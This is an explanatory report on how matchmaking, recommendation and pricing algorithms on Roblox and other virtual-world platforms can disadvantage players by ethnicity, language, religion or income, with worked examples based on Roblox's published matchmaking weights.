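# Discrimination by algorithms in virtual worlds: how it arises, how to detect it and what standards apply

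## Virtual worlds, the algorithms that sort people in them, and what counts as discrimination

A virtual world is a shared, lasting online environment in which people act through avatars, the figures that represent them. Roblox, VRChat and Horizon Worlds are among the best-known platforms, and users have built millions of the worlds on them. Algorithms determine much of what happens to a visitor, including which worlds appear on the home page, which strangers are there on arrival and who can talk to whom. The results can disadvantage people of a particular ethnicity, language, religion or income level, even when the software has no record of these characteristics, because a language setting or a list of friends often carries much the same information.

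Virtual worlds do not require a headset. In *The governance gap*, an opinion piece on policy for the "metaverse", Engelbrecht (2026) uses Bell's 2008 definition of a virtual world as "a synchronous, persistent network of people, represented as avatars, facilitated by networked computers". "Synchronous" means that people are there at the same time, and "persistent" means that the place continues to exist after they leave. Engelbrecht counts the belief that such worlds must use virtual reality among the damaging errors of recent writing, and traces the history of virtual worlds back to MUD1, a text-only game from 1979. A definition that required headsets would exclude Roblox players on phones, computers and consoles, and nearly everything new in Horizon Worlds.

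A popular world cannot hold all its visitors in one place, so the platform runs many copies of it at once. Each running copy is called a server and holds a limited number of players. Two people can open the same world at the same time, be placed on different servers and never see each other.

### The platforms in 2026

Roblox is by far the largest platform with a current public user count. It averaged 138 million daily users in the third quarter of 2026, up from 123 million in the previous quarter but down from 152 million a year earlier (Takahashi, *Roblox grows revenues in Q3 by 16%, but stock falls*, 2026). Daily users grew 37% in India and 33% in Japan over the year, even though the total fell (Mobilegamer.biz, *Roblox shares fall as it beats billings guidance but growth stalls*, 2026).

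VRChat reports how many people are online at one moment, which can't be compared with Roblox's count of daily users. The company's own figures, in Road to VR's *‘VRChat’ Reveals Key Stats, Claiming Significant Growth in Japanese Usership*, are a daily average of 100,000 and a record of 158,192, set in February 2026 during a concert in Japanese. VRChat also announced 3.9-fold growth in Japan but gave no starting number or period, so that figure shows little more than the direction of change. On both platforms, though, someone has to decide whether the design should bring Japanese speakers and English speakers together.

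The size of Meta's Horizon Worlds is the hardest of the three to estimate. In *Our Renewed Focus in 2026*, Ryan (2026) announced for Meta that Worlds would become "almost exclusively mobile" and reported that monthly mobile users had more than quadrupled in 2025, but gave no absolute number. *Omniscience for the Masses*, a recent survey of platforms by Mengascini, Aurelio and colleagues (2026), gives a figure of 300,000 users, which dates from 2022.

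Luna (2026), in *Meta Removing Worlds From Horizon Mobile App, May Rebrand As Meta VR*, reports that Meta decided in March to drop Horizon Worlds from its headsets as part of the move to mobile. Within days it partly reversed the decision and withdrew headset support only from worlds built on its newer engine. In September the company confirmed that Worlds would largely move to a new app, Horizon Create, and would also be open to people on Facebook and Instagram. By November some users of the existing app had lost its feed of worlds. An audit of how Horizon Worlds recommended places in 2025 would therefore describe a system that Meta is dismantling. Once people arrive from Facebook and Instagram, the algorithms on those platforms will presumably also help determine who sees which world.

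### One player, from login to conversation

Elif, an invented player, lives in Berlin and logs in to Roblox on an old phone set to Turkish. The company publishes enough about its design for an outsider to trace part of her path through the system, but design documents describe how a system should work and don't show how it affects people in practice.

She may already have passed an age check. According to Mobilegamer.biz, 64% of Roblox's daily users worldwide had completed one by the end of September 2026, and 75% in the United States. Roblox later uses her age when it picks a server.

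Next, Elif sees the home page, which is filled with worlds by a recommender, the system that selects and orders what a user sees. Roblox recently shifted its recommendations towards games that keep players over the long term and away from those that earn quickly. Such a change moves the attention of millions of people between worlds at once, but Elif would notice only that the page looks different. Money also influences which worlds get attention. More than 70 of the 100 games where players spend most ran sponsored advertisements.

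When a player chooses a world on Roblox, matchmaking automatically selects which server they join, and so which other people they join. Roblox's *Attributes and signals* publicly lists the data involved, including the player's language setting, age, likely connection delay and how much they have played the game in the past 28 days. The list also covers how full each server is and whether it already has a friend of the player or anyone at the same IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection, which a household usually shares). Roblox's *Server scoring* explains that Roblox uses such data to score every server and sends the player to the one with the highest score. The list does not include ethnicity, religion or income. It does include device type, but this doesn't affect the score unless the builder of the world changes the setting.

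Roblox also places each player in a text chat group whose members can write to one another. The score takes into account the share of people on a server with whom Elif could chat, and whether she has voice chat switched on. Her chat group therefore helps determine whom she meets as well as whom she can talk to, and an error in assigning it would affect both.

If she opens the shop, the price of a pass, which buys a privilege inside a world, can depend on her location. Roblox's *Introducing Regional Pricing for Passes* describes a scheme in which the company sets prices by region and adjusts them as economic conditions change. Users get the default price if Roblox cannot determine their location or if they connect through a VPN (a service that hides where a connection comes from). A platform may also use a recommender to rank the clothes and other items in its shop for each user.

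### Who makes which decision

Roblox controls the home page, the chat groups and the standard matchmaking. Creators, as the platforms call the people who build worlds, control more than a visitor might guess.

For their survey, Mengascini and colleagues identified 25 platforms that support user-built worlds. They read the developer documentation for all of them, tried the building tools of 19 and examined five closely: Roblox, Horizon Worlds, VRChat, Spatial and Frame. On all five, builders could write rules that changed how objects looked and behaved during play, although Frame has since withdrawn scripting. Builders could also read where each avatar stood and move it. These abilities are enough to make a door that opens only for some visitors, whatever the platform's own algorithms do.

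Platforms differ more in how much control they give builders over sound. Roblox lets a builder route any player's microphone to any loudspeaker in the world, so players can hear each other without standing nearby. In VRChat, a voice stays attached to its avatar, but the builder can change how loud it is and how far it carries. Horizon Worlds, Spatial and Frame tie sound strictly to position and distance. If other players cannot hear a group on VRChat, the builder's settings might therefore be the cause, while the same complaint on Horizon Worlds would need another explanation. The survey covered only powers that affect privacy, on platforms with headset support and free access, so it doesn't show who controls recommendations or prices.

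On Roblox those powers overlap. According to Roblox's *Customize your matchmaking configuration*, builders can change how much each kind of data counts in matchmaking or add kinds of their own. They can set the system to group players who share a characteristic or to mix players who differ in it. Roblox's examples, such as guild membership and skill rating, are harmless, but the tool works on any data a builder has stored about players, which could in principle include how much each has spent. Roblox also experiments continually with candidate signals, the quantities used in scoring, and adds each new signal to the default settings. Builders who keep those settings get the changes automatically, so the results of testing a game's matchmaking may not hold a few months later.

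Both the builder and Roblox determine prices. According to Roblox's *Introducing Regional Pricing for Developer Products*, the builder picks a default price and decides whether to use regional pricing, and Roblox then sets the price for each region, which the builder cannot change. Under Roblox's *Managed pricing*, a single opt-in now covers both regional pricing and automated price testing.

This makes it hard to assign blame. Suppose Elif keeps ending up with only Turkish speakers. The cause could be the platform's standard matchmaking, one builder's settings, or simply the audience of that world. An outsider who cannot see the settings can still compare worlds. If the pattern appears across many unrelated worlds, the platform's default becomes the more likely cause.

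### Direct discrimination, indirect discrimination and proxies

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a trait such as ethnicity. US law calls it disparate treatment. A builder who keeps a list of players known to be Roma, and writes a script that turns them away at the door, discriminates directly.

Indirect discrimination means applying one rule to everybody when the rule burdens one group more and lacks adequate justification. The related American term is disparate impact. On Roblox, for example, anyone using a VPN in a region where the local price is lower than the default pays more than their neighbours. If members of a religious minority there used VPNs far more than others because they feared surveillance, the minority would pay more even though the rule never mentions religion. Nobody has shown that such a group difference exists on Roblox. Roblox might argue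 that without the rule, people in rich countries would fake their location to get the lower price. That is a serious argument, but whether it is good enough depends on legal tests and on what else the company could have done.

A proxy is a piece of data that stands in for a trait because the two tend to go together, as language setting does for national origin. More precisely, data D is a proxy for trait T when the probability of T among people with D differs from the probability of T among everyone. Suppose a region has 10,000 players, of whom 1,000 come from Turkish families. Of those 1,000, 400 keep their device in Turkish, as do 45 of the other 9,000. A player picked at random has a 10% chance of coming from a Turkish family, compared with about 90% (400 in 445) for a player picked from those with the Turkish setting.

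So the Turkish setting is a strong proxy, but it misses 600 of the 1,000 players from Turkish families. If a matchmaking rule harms players with that setting, the 400 who use it bear all of the harm, but the average across all 1,000 will look mild. Those 400 probably also have the weakest German. A check that reported only the group average would overlook the players who are harmed most.

Both direct and indirect discrimination can involve proxies. A matchmaking system that groups players by language so that they can understand each other may separate ethnic groups as a side effect, in which case the issue is indirect discrimination. A builder who blocks users with the Turkish language setting to keep Turks out treats people worse because of their origin. This fits the definition of direct discrimination, even if the builder's script checks only the language setting.

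### The odd case of income

Discrimination law seldom protects people on the ground of income, because charging money is ordinary commerce and a shop does not wrong poor people merely by putting a price on a hat. Roblox even presents regional pricing as a way to offer accessible prices in different economic regions. But these prices depend on the wealth of the region, not the person, so Elif, who plays on an old phone, still pays the Berlin price.

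The ethical objection is stronger when the disadvantage affects things that are not for sale. If a system steered players with cheap phones or no purchases towards emptier servers, or showed them to fewer potential friends, they would lose company and standing because of what they can afford, and most of them would never find out. Children have even less say, because they choose neither the phone nor the family budget. Income also correlates with ethnicity in many countries, so a rule that sorts players by spending may amount to indirect ethnic discrimination, which the law does cover.

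### Which data can stand in for which trait

In the table below, "documented" means that a platform itself uses the data to represent the trait or something close to it. "Plausible" means that the link is reasonable to expect based on life outside virtual worlds, where friends often share a background and many surnames are concentrated in one community. Its strength inside a virtual world is an inference. A dash marks a link too weak or indirect to assume.

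| Data | Ethnicity | Language | Religion | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language setting | Plausible, through national origin | Documented: Roblox matches players on it | Plausible, but weak | – |
| Location | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible | Documented for regions: Roblox prices by it |
| Friends or shared IP address | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible |
| Device | – | – | – | Plausible |
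| Spending | – | – | – | Plausible |
| Worlds visited | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible, for instance a place of worship | – |
| Name | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible | – |
| Avatar clothing | Plausible | – | Plausible, for instance a headscarf | Plausible, if the items cost money |

Only two cells have the stronger label, and both need a qualification. Many bilingual people leave their device in English, so the setting reflects their choice of menu language more than their first language. Roblox can learn about a region's economy from a user's location, but almost nothing about any one household there.

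There is no documented entry for religion. The most likely signals seem to be clothing and the worlds a player visits, but both are ambiguous. Any avatar can wear a headscarf, which may be an expression of faith or a costume, and a player might visit a virtual mosque to pray, for a school project or by accident. Several weak signals together could still identify believers fairly well, particularly if their friends show the same signals. A system that learned from such data would not need anyone to have recorded a player's religion.

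## Finding where matchmaking can separate groups

Roblox publishes the data it uses in matchmaking and the calculations it runs on them, so outsiders can examine matchmaking more closely than most of its other systems. An auditor can calculate which server a given player should join, then work out which groups the rule would tend to keep apart. This shows how matchmaking could separate groups, but not how much it does, because that depends on who is online and which servers are running. Nobody has published a measurement of how mixed Roblox's servers are.

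### How Roblox scores a server

The score of a server is a weighted sum:

server score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is a signal, scaled between 0 and 1, and each w is that signal's weight. Roblox doesn't allow negative weights, so a bad match on one signal adds fewer points than a good match would, but never subtracts any.

The table gives the default weights as they stood in June 2026. The last column is an inference about what each signal might track.

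| Signal | Weight | What it measures | Trait it might track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends | 15 | 1 if a friend, or anyone at the same IP address, is on the server; otherwise 0 | Ethnicity, religion, language, income |
| Latency | 3 | Falls from 1 to 0 as extra delay rises from 0 to 100 milliseconds | Ethnicity and language, through location |
| Text Chat | 3 | Share of players who can exchange text with the newcomer | Mainly age |
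| Occupancy | 2 | Share of the server's places already taken | – |
| Play History | 2 | Closeness of the newcomer's recent playing time to the server's average | Income, weakly |
| Language | 2 | Share of players with the newcomer's language setting | National origin |
| Age | 1 | Closeness to the server's average age; gaps of 25 years or more score 0 | – |
| Voice Chat | 1 | Share of players with the newcomer's voice chat setting | – |
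| Device Type | 0 | Share of players on the newcomer's type of device | Income |

To calculate Play History, Roblox takes the logarithm of the minutes someone has played a game in the past 28 days, so going from 10 minutes to 100 counts as much as going from 100 to 1,000. A newcomer with 10 minutes loses about 0.87 points on a server whose average corresponds to 1,000 minutes. The table lists income because children who share a phone with their siblings, or whose families ration mobile data, probably play less. Nobody has tested this link between income and play time on Roblox.

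These weights have changed before. Roblox (2025) announced the Text Chat signal in November 2025, for release in early December. *Chat Restrictions Rolled Out to Australia and NZ*, a news summary for Roblox developers, reports that the Friends weight rose from 10 to 15 around the same time. The page on signals, updated in August 2026, still lists the same nine signals. But Roblox keeps tuning the system. Early that year, its *An Update on Our Age Check to Chat Fast Follow Roadmap* mentioned several matchmaking improvements within two weeks. Auditors should therefore record the date of the weights they assume.

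### A choice between two servers

Suppose Elif, the Berlin player with her phone set to Turkish, has no friends online. She can join server A, where 80% of players share her language setting, or server B, where 10% do. The servers are otherwise alike. Language adds 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 points to A's score and 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 to B's, so A scores 1.4 points higher.

A slower connection to A could cancel that lead. Each extra millisecond of delay subtracts 3/100 = 0.03 points, and 1.4 divided by 0.03 is about 47. Elif will go to A unless her connection to it is more than about 47 milliseconds slower than her connection to B. A player might not notice that much delay while dressing an avatar, but would in a fast shooting game.

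Fullness and language both have a weight of 2, so a difference in one can offset an equal difference in the other. If A were 20% full and B 90% full, the two would tie. A small language group that has just begun to fill a server can therefore lose its next member to a crowded server where hardly anyone shares that member's language.

Matching players by language adds more delay for some than for others. A German speaker in Berlin will find German on most nearby servers, so the match adds no delay. Elif may find Turkish speakers only on a server further away, and the default weights allow up to 47 milliseconds of delay to place her with them. She may prefer that. But if she speaks fluent German and never changed the menu language on a hand-me-down phone, she gets a slower game because of a language match she didn't ask for.

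The Latency signal does protect people with poor connections in one way. Roblox compares each server's delay with the best the player could get from any reachable data centre, and ignores differences beyond 100 milliseconds. Suppose a player in a remote town has a best possible delay of 120 milliseconds. If Roblox applied the limit to total delay instead, every server would score 0 on latency for that player, and Roblox could choose one on the other side of the world based on language and the other signals. Because it uses the player's own best delay as the baseline, nearby servers still score higher.

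### How a slight lean becomes a split

A preference for similar company can produce far more separation than anyone wants. The economist Thomas Schelling showed this in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971) using two kinds of pieces on a grid with some empty squares. Each piece stands for a household that moves only if too few of its neighbours are of its own kind. Each move changes the neighbourhood for other households, which may then move too, and a mixed grid turns into large uniform blocks. In common computer versions of the model, households that want only about 30% of their neighbours to be similar end up with about 70%.

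In Schelling's model, a household stays where it is once it has enough similar neighbours. Matchmaking has no such threshold, because the Language score keeps rising until everyone on the server has the same setting. However, separation on servers is limited because players leave after a while and the mixture starts afresh.

An invented example shows the feedback. Two servers hold 20 players each and are half full. Server A has six players with the Turkish setting and four with the German, and server B has the reverse. New players with the Turkish and German settings arrive alternately. They have no friends online, and the servers differ only in language and fullness. For the first Turkish-setting player, A scores 2.2 and B scores 1.8, so the player joins A. For the German-setting player who arrives next, A scores about 1.8 and B scores 2.2, so that player joins B. Each arrival widens the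 gap in scores for later players. When both servers are full, A has 16 players with the Turkish setting and B has four, so a split of 60 to 40 has become 80 to 20.

If both servers had begun with five of each, the German player would instead have followed the first Turkish player to A, because A was now slightly fuller and the difference in language was too small to matter. The default weights push groups further apart only when the existing difference is large enough to outweigh the preference for a busier server. A difference of that size could easily arise from the hour of day or from a group of friends arriving together.

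### Friends outweigh everything else

The other eight weights add up to 14. A server with one of Elif's friends scores at least 15 and a server without one scores at most 14, so if a friend's server has room, she will join it however slow it is and whatever language people speak there. This may not have been guaranteed before Text Chat was added. If the remaining weights were the same then, they added up to 11, which could in principle outweigh a Friends weight of 10.

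People tend to befriend others like themselves, which sociologists call homophily. Where friendships in a school or town already divide along ethnic or religious lines, the Friends signal reproduces that division in the virtual world, more reliably than the Language signal could. Roblox can defend the signal because many people log in only to play with friends, and few would want to be kept apart from them to make servers more mixed. How the signal groups strangers is a more awkward question. A server with 20 places holds Elif, perhaps two friends and 17 other people, many of whom also followed a friend there.

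The large Friends weight also makes the small weights matter more than they seem to. The first of a group of friends to log in has nobody to follow, so language, delay and the other signals determine where that person goes. The rest then follow, so two points for language can determine where a group of five ends up.

Players who share an IP address count as preferred company, just as friends do. This keeps siblings together, but it also covers everyone in a school, a refugee hostel or an internet café. Some mobile operators put many customers behind a single public address, and the published definition makes no exception for them. Strangers on the same cheap network might therefore count as preferred company too, though it is not known whether this happens in practice.

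Players also befriend people they meet on a server, and the matchmaking signal that groups friends will then place them together again. Anything that affects who becomes friends, including friend suggestions, therefore feeds back into matchmaking. There seem to be no studies of friend suggestions in virtual worlds, so the evidence comes from models of social networks.

In *Link recommendations*, Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues (2022) simulated networks of 1,000 people, 30% of them in a minority. They varied how strongly each group linked to its own members, then ran five recommendation algorithms for 30 rounds. In every round, each person gained one recommended link and lost one at random. The algorithms used only data on who was linked to whom, not group membership. They then ranked everyone by PageRank, a measure that treats people as important if important people link to them, and calculated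 the minority's share of the top tenth.

Four of the five algorithms reduced the minority's visibility more often than the majority's. The exception was Node2Vec, which places people on a kind of map by their connections and suggests those nearby. The other four also made popular people more popular. But for three of these four, the typical change in the minority's visibility was close to zero, and the losses were concentrated in networks where both groups linked mainly to each other. Ferrara and colleagues describe the analysis as theoretical and did not check it against a real network.

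A larger simulation produced the opposite result for some minorities. In *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems*, Fabbri, Croci and colleagues (2021) started with 500,000 users of Tuenti, a Spanish social network, and rewired some of their links to create different degrees of homophily. Simulated users could accept or reject each suggestion. Minorities that linked mostly among themselves gained more than their share of exposure from every algorithm, while those that linked mostly to outsiders lost exposure. The two groups in the original data were divided by age, at 16, rather than by ethnicity or religion.

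The findings are compatible, since in the simulations by Ferrara and colleagues, too, a minority could gain visibility if it kept to itself more than the majority did. *Minorities in networks and algorithms* (2022), an overview, describes a model of how networks grow without a recommender. In that model, minorities had the fewest connections at a middling level of homophily and gained connections again as homophily rose further. An auditor can't assume that friend suggestions harm a minority without knowing how its members already link to others.

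Node2Vec looked best on visibility, but when both groups already kept largely to themselves, it deepened the separation by increasing the share of links inside each group. On Roblox, where a friendship link decides which server a person joins, this separation could matter more than visibility.

### The chat rule and its side effects

The Text Chat signal has a weight of 3, more than Language. According to Roblox, it depends on whether players have turned on in-game chat, have completed an age check and are close in age. Age adds another point towards grouping players of similar age. Roblox's *[Test] Optimizing Social Context through Experience Chat Visibility* confirms that the company intends to put similar age groups on the same server, so a wrong age estimate can place a child with players from another age group.

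The rule's introduction is a rare example of matchmaking pressure that fell on particular countries. In December 2025 Roblox began to require age checks for chat in Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands only. *Chat Restrictions Rolled Out to Australia and NZ* says that players there who had passed the check still couldn't chat with unchecked players elsewhere, and that users reported quiet servers. Under the new signal, a server would score higher for a Dutch player who had passed if it was full of others who had passed, most of whom were then in the same three countries. The rule had nothing to do with national origin, but for some weeks it would have pushed players from these countries together, though there are no figures on how much it did so.

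Roblox has since extended the checks to every country where it offers chat, but by the end of January 2026 only 45% of its 144 million daily users had completed one, according to Roblox's *Moving Beyond Self-Reported Age* (2026). Players who haven't passed a check can't chat with anyone, so every server scores 0 for them on this signal and it doesn't affect where they go. Those who have passed will tend to avoid servers full of unchecked players, who would end up with one another by default, on servers where few people can speak.

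The chat rule could partly separate some communities from everyone else if they avoid the check more than others do. The check requires a face scan or an identity document. Families without secure immigration status may be reluctant to provide either, and so may people whose religion discourages images of the face. An auditor could look for this plausible case of indirect discrimination, but Roblox does not break down its published completion rates by ethnicity or religion.

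### What builders can change

Builders can change the default weights and add up to two signals of their own. Roblox opened this custom matchmaking to all games in early November 2025, according to its *Weekly Recap* (2025). The company suggests raising the Language weight in games that depend on teamwork or conversation.

Even a modest increase in a signal's weight can decide which server a player joins. With a Language weight of 5, the gap between 80% and 10% is worth 3.5 points. The Latency signal can contribute at most 3, so Elif would join server A no matter how slow it was. Roblox advises builders to make small adjustments, but the formula doesn't limit weights, and one example in the documentation uses weights above 10,000. A custom signal with a weight of 100 would outweigh all nine defaults together, including the one for friends, whenever two servers differed by 30 percentage points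 on it.

For data that come in categories, such as a player's team or guild, the setting "Cluster" raises the score of servers with many players in the newcomer's category, and "Diversify" raises the score of servers with few. Diversify can isolate members of a small group, even though it seems to prevent separation. Suppose a builder applied it to language. For Elif, who speaks Turkish, a server with no Turkish speakers would score 1, and a server where four of 20 players speak Turkish would score 0.8. She would join the first, and each later Turkish speaker would also join a server with no Turkish speakers until none were left. Every server would look mixed, but hardly any Turkish speakers would have someone to speak Turkish with.

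In Roblox's documentation, the template for Diversify correctly subtracts the share of similar players from 1, but the worked example beneath it omits the subtraction. With 15 similar players out of 19, the template gives 0.21 and the example gives 0.79. Anyone who copied the example into an audit would mistake clustered groups for mixed ones.

Builders can use Device Type to sort players by income without meaning to. They have a good reason to raise its weight from 0, because players can usually aim faster with a mouse than with a touchscreen. But suppose a game has 1,000 players, half of them from poorer families, and that 80% of the poorer half and 50% of the richer half play on phones. If matchmaking completely separated phones from other devices, about 62% of the players on phone servers would come from poorer families, compared with about 29% on the other servers. The numbers are invented,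 and complete separation is the extreme case. The signal also ignores the price of a device, so it treats an expensive new phone and Elif's old one the same.

The safeguards are partial. Builders can use the player data they have stored, but a reply that appears to come from staff, in the discussion under Roblox's *[Beta] Introducing Custom Matchmaking with Custom Signals*, rules out personally identifiable information such as age or address. This ban would presumably stop a builder from storing a player's religion labelled as such, but it is less clear that it would prevent clustering by membership of a guild whose members all come from one country. When the feature opened to everyone, one of the first users to reply to Roblox worried about "stuff like segregation". The worry was reasonable, although no case has come to light.

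A custom configuration can also come to differ from the default as Roblox adds new signals. Each new signal enters a custom configuration with a weight of 0, so it has no effect until the builder raises the weight. If a builder customised a game in November 2025 and hasn't updated the configuration since, the Text Chat signal would have no effect there today. Two similar games may therefore sort players by different rules, and players could not guess why.

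Some players reach a server without going through the scoring system. According to another apparent staff reply to Roblox's beta announcement, the system applies when someone presses Play and when a builder moves players to another part of a game without naming a server. It doesn't apply when the builder sends them to a specific or reserved server. Many competitive games gather players in a lobby, where the builder's own code divides them up. Roblox's *New Chat APIs* describes a tool that such code can use to check which players can chat with one another, and forbids builders to use the results to build profiles of players. An auditor who finds separation in a lobby-based game should check that code before attributing the separation to Roblox's weights.

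### Matching for engagement or spending

All of Roblox's default signals describe how well a player suits a server. Matchmaking can also serve the company's interests directly, by choosing the match after which players are most likely to keep playing or spend money.

Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017), in *EOMM*, described a way to match players in two-player games so that fewer quit. Four of the seven researchers worked at the games publisher Electronic Arts, and their data came from one of its games. Of players who had just lost three matches in a row, 5.1% stopped playing for the next week, about twice the rate after the least discouraging sequences of results. The method first estimates who will win from both players' skill. It then uses each player's recent history to predict how likely they are to quit after each possible result, and adds the two players' risks for every possible pair.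 It picks the set of pairs with the lowest total risk. A player on a losing streak might therefore get an easy opponent.

In a simulation, this worked better than matching players of equal skill, but the researchers don't report using it on live players. They also note that a company could aim for something other than retention, such as time in the game "or even spending".

That change of aim would alter how much each player counts. When the goal is to keep people playing, every player's risk of quitting counts equally, but when the goal is total spending, a child who never buys anything matters only through their effect on what others spend. Suppose two players pay and two don't, and each payer spends two dollars after beating a weaker opponent but one dollar after playing the other payer. Pairing the payers with each other brings in two dollars, while pairing each with a weaker non-payer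 brings in four, so the system would give payers easy wins against non-payers. A test that looked only for separation would miss this disadvantage to poorer players, because every match would be mixed by income.

Activision, another large publisher, obtained a US patent in 2017 for matchmaking that encourages purchases. One version places a newer player alongside an expert who uses an item the newer player might want to buy. The company said at the time that it had not used the method in any game, and the patent itself is weak evidence that anyone uses it.

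There is better evidence that companies test matchmaking on live players and judge it by its effect on engagement. *CUPID* (2024) describes an online experiment in a team battle game with a system that rearranges players after a first round of matching. The system was meant to make battles fairer and give players the positions they prefer, but the researchers also measured how often people gave up waiting and how many battles they played. They reported that engagement improved significantly and presented this as a benefit to players, which it may well have been.

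Since November 2025, Roblox has let builders run experiments that compare matchmaking configurations by playtime, retention and revenue per user. Spending can therefore shape matchmaking even when it isn't one of the signals. A builder who tries ten configurations and keeps the one that earns most has optimised matchmaking for revenue, even if all ten use only language, delay and device. There is no public figure for how many builders choose configurations this way.

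### Whether talking together justifies sorting by language

Despite the worry about separation, there is a good case for the Language signal, and it is strongest for speakers of minority languages. Suppose 2% of a game's players speak Elif's language and Roblox filled its 20-place servers at random. She would find at least one other speaker on only about a third of her visits. Speakers of the majority language would hardly notice if Roblox removed the signal. Matching by delay is even easier to defend, because distance slows a connection whatever anyone intends, and stuttering spoils a game for everyone.

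Roblox's version is also milder than what some matchmaking software allows. AccelByte, which sells such software to game studios, lets them make language a strict condition. AccelByte's *Configure match rulesets* describes a queue in which studios can relax the rules on skill, team size and region as players wait longer. A strict language rule could make small language groups wait much longer than others. If 100 players joined the queue every minute and two of them spoke Turkish, a ten-player match in Turkish would take about five minutes to assemble, against about six seconds for everyone else. On Roblox, Elif gets a server at once, and the weight only affects which one.

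Roblox's default gives Language the same weight whether or not a game needs conversation. Players on an obstacle course can enjoy themselves without talking, but four players planning a robbery have to talk. Matching by language therefore helps much more in some games than in others, although it pulls groups apart equally in all of them. A builder can lower the weight, but only if they know it exists and care about the result. The rule also treats bilingual players as belonging to one language group, even though they could talk to either.

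Translation technology may also be weakening the argument for sorting players by language. Roblox's *RDC 2025* (2025) announced real-time translation among its new language tools. If translation works well enough for casual talk, players lose less by sharing a server with people who speak another language, and the company would need a different reason for keeping the weight at 2. Slang, jokes and children's spelling are hard to translate, so the quality of translation needs to be measured in real conversations.

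Roblox now lets players chat across some servers. Roblox's *An Update on Our Age Check to Chat Fast-Follow Roadmap* (2026) outlined a chat channel that would automatically join several servers, and it was live worldwide by mid-May, according to Roblox's *Weekly Recap* (2026). Elif might now play on a fast German-speaking server and still write to Turkish speakers on another, depending on which servers Roblox joins. She would still see and play with only the people on her own server.

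## Finding where recommendations, personalisation and prices can favour some groups

Once a player has picked a world, matchmaking chooses which copy of it, or server, they join. Players usually start choosing a world on the home page, where over 90% of Roblox's traffic began in 2025, according to VentureBeat. Roblox publishes the signals that order this page and sorts them into two levels of importance, but it doesn't publish their weights. Outsiders can therefore work out which kinds of players a signal might disadvantage, but they can't calculate a world's rank the way they can for a server, because Roblox publishes weights only for matchmaking.

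### How Roblox fills the home page

The main list on the page is called Recommended for You. Roblox's *Discovery*, a guide for builders updated in June 2026, describes two stages. Retrieval cuts millions of games down to a set that a particular user might enjoy, and ranking then puts that set in order for the user.

A builder with money can use advertising to get a game tested sooner, because visits from ads, like those from friends, search or charts, can speed up the game's entry into retrieval, the first stage. Advertising can't buy the game a better position in the list, because in the second stage, ranking, Roblox counts only the behaviour of people who found the game through Recommended for You.

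The table gives the eight signals. The last column is inference, since Roblox publishes no figures by group.

| Signal | What it measures | How it might disadvantage a group |
|---|---|---|
| Play-through rate (most important) | How often users start the game after seeing it in the list | Viewers may skip a title they can't read |
| First-play bounce rate (most important) | How often users leave after less than a minute, or after one to three minutes; counts against the game | Weak devices crash |
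| Play days (most important) | Number of days on which the average user plays | Some communities meet weekly |
| Playtime (most important) | Average time in the game, up to 60 minutes a day | Children share phones or ration data |
| Co-play days (important) | Days on which users return to play with friends | Members of small communities may have few friends on Roblox |
| Qualified play sessions (important) | Meaningful sessions per user who came from the home page | Weak devices crash |
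| Spend days (important) | Days on which the average user spends Robux, the platform's currency | Income |
| Robux spent (important) | Amount the average user spends | Income and regional prices |

Roblox measures playing and spending over three periods: the first day, days 2 to 7 and days 8 to 28. A virtual church or mosque with a weekly service would do badly on the number of days played. Someone who never missed a service would have three play days in the last period, while a fan of a pet-raising game could have 21. The measure does not take religion into account and probably does a good job of finding games people like, but it favours games that people play daily.

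The published definitions leave some doubt about what counts as a bounce. Roblox's second-quarter letter to shareholders (2026) describes one as typically an exit within 30 to 90 seconds. An exit after two minutes would count under the builders' guide but not under the letter.

### What changed in 2026

Until June, Roblox's Recommended For You list relied on what players did in their first seven days. Roblox then extended the period to 28 days and split an older measure of worthwhile visits into play-through rate and bounce rate, according to its *Recommended For You Algorithm Improvements That Better Value Long-Term Retention*. Spending was already among the signals. According to Roblox's *Optimizing Discovery*, the company had found that games with exciting thumbnails but little substance were displacing games that people kept playing.

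The change cost Roblox money in the short run. The company told shareholders that the new version of its algorithm deliberately gave more exposure to games that retain players "at the expense of near term monetization". On the accompanying earnings call, Roblox (2026) said that the drop in spending came mainly from American children under 13. The algorithm had begun to show those children fewer games built around quick sales, which looks like a gain for families with little to spend.

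Roblox soon planned a partial correction. In *Boost Your Discovery by Building Games People Want to Play*, Ciancutti, Roblox's chief growth officer, announced an update for late August or early September that would distribute games more widely if they were strong in both retention and spending. Games strong in only one might lose some exposure. The June guide warns builders that a game can lose exposure if rivals are better at "engaging players". In Ciancutti's version, this became "engaging and monetizing players".

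Whether the update went live is unconfirmed. Ciancutti promised a notice at launch, but none has been found, and at the end of October Mobilegamer.biz still described an algorithm that prioritised long-term retention over short-term revenue. An auditor who tests the list today should allow for either version.

### When spending counts in a world's favour

Roblox treats spending as evidence that players enjoy a game, alongside coming back and bringing friends. This is reasonable up to a point, since people rarely pay for privileges in a game they dislike, but spending also depends on what a player can afford. Two children who love their favourite games equally may spend different amounts because only one has a parent with a credit card.

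An invented score shows what can follow. Suppose retention counts for 80% and spending for 20%, with both scaled from 0 to 1:

score = 0.8 × retention + 0.2 × spending

World A has a retention of 0.60 and a spending of 0.80, so it scores 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.64. World B, which is popular with poorer players, has a retention of 0.65 and a spending of 0.20, so it scores 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.56. A ranks higher, though B has higher retention. B would need a retention of 0.75 to match A's score. Even a small weight on spending puts A ahead, as long as it is above about 8%.

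Whose spending enters the score matters as much as the weight. If the score used one average for everybody, A would outrank B on every home page, including Elif's. But Roblox calls its ranking personalised. If the system predicted each viewer's own behaviour, and predicted that Elif would spend almost nothing in either world, say 0.05, A would score 0.49 for her and B 0.53, so she would see B first. B's builder would then lose out, because the system would seldom show B to people with money. Roblox defines the signals as averages over users but doesn't explain how it adapts them to a viewer, so the harm to poorer players could be anywhere between these two cases.

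On the earnings call, Roblox said it would use data from age checks to target recommendations by region and age group, and that this should help recover some of the lost spending. Targeting by region could show Elif more worlds that people around her enjoy, but it could also lead the system to show the most lucrative worlds wherever people can pay for them.

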